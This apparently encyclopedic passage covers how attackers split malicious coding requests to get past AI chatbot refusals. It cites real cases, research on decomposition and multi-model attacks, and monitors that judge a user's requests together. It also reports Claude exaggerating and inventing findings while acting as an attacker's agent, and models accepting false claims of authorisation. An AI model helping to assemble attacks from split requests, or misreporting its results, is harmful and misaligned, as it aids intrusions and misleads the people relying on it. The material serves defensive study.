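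OpenAI gave a similar account of its own users in 2024. According to ITPro's *OpenAI says hackers keep trying to use its services for cyber attacks*, the company had disrupted more than 20 attempts to misuse its models that year, and said that efforts to build malware with them seemed to have largely failed. OpenAI could see conversations that outsiders could not, but it also had an interest in reporting that misuse had failed.

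Low observed use is compatible with the laboratory results because working code is only one part of an attack. Pa Pa and colleagues gave the example of ransomware, whose operators need reliable servers to control it, a way to negotiate with victims and a payment method that the police cannot trace. Mercer and Watson added that attackers have to balance what a program does against the risk of detection, and that the models of the time lacked the judgement to do this.

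Many criminals also had little need for new malware. Mercer and Watson cited the security company CrowdStrike's figure that 75% of the intrusions detected in the previous year had involved no malware. Attackers often stole or bought a password and logged in. Those who wanted malware could already copy or buy it, and one forum member told others that they could search for what they were asking ChatGPT to write.

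Unskilled forum members had the most to gain from using a chatbot to write malware. Sophos found that they were eager to try but often could not get past the refusals or understand the errors in the code they received. Skilled programmers could do both, but they could also write the code themselves, so ChatGPT mainly saved them time. This help would hardly show up in a count of novel malware, because a finished program doesn't show whether a chatbot wrote part of it.

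## Split requests in real attacks, and the defences against them, 2025–2026

The company that runs a chatbot can read a user's requests even when the finished program shows no trace of them. From 2025, AI companies and security firms published cases of real attackers splitting their requests, based on account records and logs the attackers had left behind. The attackers who gained most already had technical skills. AI companies can catch more of this misuse by judging a user's requests together, but these checks also flag legitimate programmers and security testers.

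### Malware built in pieces

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (October 2025) describes the case closest to Mulgrew's. People who seemed to belong to Russian-speaking criminal groups asked ChatGPT for malicious code, and it refused. They then asked for "building-block code", such as functions for reading saved passwords or sending files out of a computer, and probably assembled it elsewhere. ChatGPT had also refused Mulgrew's request for malicious code, and he too had assembled the pieces himself.

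Unlike Mulgrew, who was running a test, these users apparently meant to attack people. They were not beginners, since many of their requests required deep knowledge of Windows and repeated debugging. OpenAI disabled their accounts and found no evidence that ChatGPT had given them anything they could not have got from public sources. OpenAI could not see what they did with the code afterwards.

Four months earlier, OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) had described a malware developer who spread the work over many accounts. The developer opened each account with a temporary email address, held one conversation about one small improvement to the program, then abandoned the account for a new one. The finished malware stole login details and reached victims inside a fake copy of a popular gaming tool.

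Like Mulgrew, the developer split the task, but also used throwaway accounts, which made it harder for OpenAI to see that the requests belonged together. OpenAI still detected the activity but did not explain how it linked the accounts. It banned them and worked with the hosting site to remove the fake tool. Samples of the malware had appeared on VirusTotal, but OpenAI saw no sign that it had spread widely.

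### An espionage campaign run with AI agents

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a larger operation in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 it detected a group using Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic identified the group as Chinese and state-sponsored, and confirmed a handful of break-ins. The group used Claude as an agent, meaning a model that can run commands and operate other software as well as answer questions.

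The attackers built a system that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses or testing passwords, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and only the attackers' system kept track of the whole attack. The attackers also deceived Claude by claiming to work for cybersecurity firms and to be testing defences.

Mulgrew had asked ChatGPT for pieces of code and joined them by hand, whereas in this campaign software did most of the joining. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. The sustained activity eventually led to the campaign's detection, and Anthropic then spent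 ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

### How much skill the attackers needed

In January 2026 Check Point revealed VoidLink, a sophisticated set of tools for attacking Linux systems. Its researchers first thought a coordinated team had built it. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), files that the developer had exposed by mistake showed that one person had built it by directing an AI coding agent. The agent wrote more than 88,000 lines of code and produced a first working version in about a week. Check Point thought the project would normally have taken three teams 30 weeks.

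VoidLink is better evidence than Mulgrew's guess about his own program that AI can do a team's work, because specialists examined VoidLink and mistook it for the work of a team. It still does not show how much AI helped, since nobody knows how long the developer would have needed without it. It is also a poor example of request splitting. The developer wrote a detailed plan and had the agent carry it out in stages, as legitimate programmers do, and Check Point did not report that the stages were meant to get past refusals.

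Check Point attributed VoidLink's quality to combining AI with security expertise and disciplined planning. But most people on criminal forums asked for malware as if typing into a search engine. Some traded advice on splitting prompts, such as asking for explanations first and working towards code.

Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected logs of attackers' requests to AI tools for *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026. It concluded that attackers' existing skill largely determined how much they gained from AI. Unskilled users could make malicious tools that technically worked but struggled to improve them, while skilled users built highly effective attack platforms.

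One of the weaker programmers in the logs, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, wanted a tool for overwhelming websites with traffic and said it was for testing a home network's defences. The model objected more as the real purpose became clear, but it had already supplied the basic tool. The case partly supports Mulgrew's claim about novices, because someone who did not understand the code still obtained a working version, but they had to argue with the model again over every later change.

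Talos found attackers splitting risky work across sessions and files, but many didn't need to, because simply saying they had permission was often enough. The most systematic splitting was in a toolkit called Hephaestus, which divided attacks among more than a dozen agents with narrow roles, none of which was given the full objective. Its operators broke into a series of systems, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that the models had resisted. The logs came from attackers who carelessly left them where researchers could find them, so they may understate what more careful attackers can do.

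### Why refusing single requests is not enough

Three months after Mulgrew's post, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, put the weakness he had used into general terms. They described a forbidden result *w* as a set of permitted pieces, *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, joined by a structure *S*:

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ)

A filter that examines each exchange separately checks only one piece of the program at a time. The user can request the other pieces in separate conversations and may never tell the model how they fit together. A more accurate filter would still lack this information, and refusing all dual-use code would make the model useless to programmers.

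Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged that the user has to know the structure, which was also Marcus Hutchins's objection to the early demonstrations. Later researchers automated that step. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), GPT-4o split 253 harmful tasks into an average of six parts each, given only the task and a description of its setting. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025), Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues had a small model split difficult biology questions, put the parts to a stronger model and combine the answers. GPT-5 refused nearly all the questions when asked directly, so it answered only about 1% correctly. With GPT-5's help, the small model answered 51% correctly. The gains were smaller for cybersecurity questions.

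Spreading the parts over separate conversations helps the attacker further. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models the parts of two harmful tasks, building a phishing kit and making a firebomb. On average, the attack succeeded in 18.7% of runs when one message contained all the parts, 26% when the parts came one by one in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a fresh session. A run counted as a success if it produced at least half the items on a checklist, so many successes were incomplete. Splitting made little difference with some models.

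Attackers can also get the parts from different companies' models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), a strong model wrote ordinary, secure code, and a weaker model that refused less often then added a security flaw. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 2 70B succeeded together in 43% of 300 tasks. Neither got much above 3% alone, even when it handled both steps. These models are now old, and another AI model graded the results, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The difficulty for defenders remains, because Anthropic would have received only innocent programming requests, and even a complete record of them would not have revealed the plan.

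### How cross-request monitoring works

Cross-request monitoring addresses cases in which one company receives enough of the parts to recognise the whole. OpenAI has said that it looks for patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions", according to Expert Insights' *OpenAI: State-Linked Groups Are Using ChatGPT For Malicious Campaigns*. It has not published the details or the accuracy of its system, but academic designs follow roughly these steps:

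1. The company links requests from the same user, usually through the account.
2. A model scores each request for suspicion, or notes what the user obtained in each session.
3. The system keeps the most telling evidence, since a full history may be too long for a model to read at once and most of it is harmless.
4. A model or a fixed rule judges the retained evidence as a whole.
5. If the result passes a threshold, the company can send the case to a human reviewer, refuse further requests or suspend the account.

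Brown and colleagues tested a monitor that picked the 30 most suspicious requests from a history of up to 400 and had a language model judge them together. They scored detectors by how often they would rank a randomly chosen harmful case above a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. Judging users instead of single requests raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86 for a large model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for a smaller model trained for the task. An attacker could still cause many more false alarms by hiding the harmful requests among innocent ones.

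Isak and Dressman's system, Magnet, records what users have received and ignores the reasons they give. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack needs. After each session, a language model reads the AI's answers and marks any components they contain on a permanent checklist for that user. Repeated or harmless sessions add no marks. Magnet raises an alarm when the marks cover a large enough share of the components for any one attack.

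A checklist for detecting document theft might include code for finding documents, hiding data in images and uploading files. Mulgrew obtained all three from ChatGPT, but an alarm triggered by any two would also flag a programmer who obtained code for finding and uploading files to write a backup tool.

On 336 test cases, a detector that judged each session separately found 44.6% of the attacks and Magnet found 75%. A simpler system that kept each user's 20 most suspicious messages found 72%, which suggests that most of the improvement came from looking across sessions at all. Isak and Dressman tested only two kinds of attack, and Magnet cannot recognise an attack that nobody has listed. They also assumed that each attacker used one account, whereas the ScopeCreep developer used multiple accounts and would have left a nearly empty checklist on each.

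*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared monitors on long conversations with AI agents. When a monitor was allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, most versions caught between 78% and 96% of the split tasks. One that read only the agent's latest message caught 78%, and one that read the whole conversation caught 96%. Reading only the latest message probably worked as well as it did because the agents often did something openly harmful before the task was complete. A monitor of that kind would have had less to detect in Mulgrew's pieces of dual-use code.

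The monitors were worse at timing. Even the best version gave its first warning after the first harmful step but before the attack was complete in only half of the cases. Most badly timed warnings came too early, before the agent had done anything harmful. One AI model had written all the test conversations, and Pramod and colleagues cautioned that good results on them do not show how well a monitor would work against someone trying to evade it.

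### The cost of false alarms

Malicious use is rare in real traffic, which makes even an accurate monitor hard to use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100,000 sessions are malicious, and that a monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Sessions | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Legitimate | 99,990 | about 1,000 | about 98,990 |

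The monitor finds nine of the ten attackers, but fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. Checking every alarm would take about 168 hours at ten minutes each. If the company suspended accounts automatically, it would lock out about 1,000 legitimate users to stop nine attackers. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks.

The published monitors were not tested under such favourable conditions. Pramod and colleagues' limit of 10% would produce about 10,000 false alarms in the same traffic. Isak and Dressman's scores imply that Magnet wrongly flagged about 4% of harmless cases. Nearly all its alarms in their test were correct, but only because half the cases were attacks.

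People who write backup software, administer networks or test security ask for the same components as attackers, so false alarms would subject them to more reviews and suspensions than someone asking for recipes. Pramod and colleagues found that monitors also make errors when the agent has refused the first harmful step. Most of the models they tried as monitors still flagged between 28% and 48% of these conversations, although the agent had done no harm. A company might want to know about the users who made these requests, but it would have to review them as well.

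CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's investigators often have to sort through accounts in a "gray zone", where users make dual-use requests that do not clearly break the rules.

### Account bans and verified access

Once a company is confident that it has found an attacker, it usually bans the account. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scams and government influence campaigns as well as hacking. In early 2026, Check Point found forum users complaining that AI companies eventually closed their accounts, which made new jailbreaks expensive to develop.

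Banning an account does not take back code that the attacker already has. The attacker can also open another account, as the ScopeCreep developer did routinely, or move to a model without guardrails. Talos saw one attacker switch to such a model after a refusal, and the second model completed the task. Running a model of this kind privately still had drawbacks in early 2026. One seller of attack tools quoted by Check Point called it "more of a burden than something productive".

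Brown and colleagues suggested that AI companies could make throwaway accounts harder to create by checking users' identities or payment details more strictly, as banks do with new customers. That would make cross-request monitoring more effective, but legitimate users would have to give up more personal information.

Identity checks could also help security professionals. Under verified access, a company confirms who someone is and what work they do before relaxing its limits on security requests. Without this, a model relies on what the user tells it. In Talos's logs, some models asked for proof of authorisation before testing a company's systems, which an honest tester might find slow but reasonable. Others accepted users' claims to own the target without proof, so attackers got the same help as professionals.

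Verifying the person would not show whether each job was authorised. One set of Talos's logs came from a Brazilian Portuguese speaker who seemed to do some legitimate consulting, with test records and a report in a security company's name. The same person had an AI model try passwords on a server after acknowledging that the server did not belong to the target. Mulgrew worked for a security company and might well have qualified for verified access.
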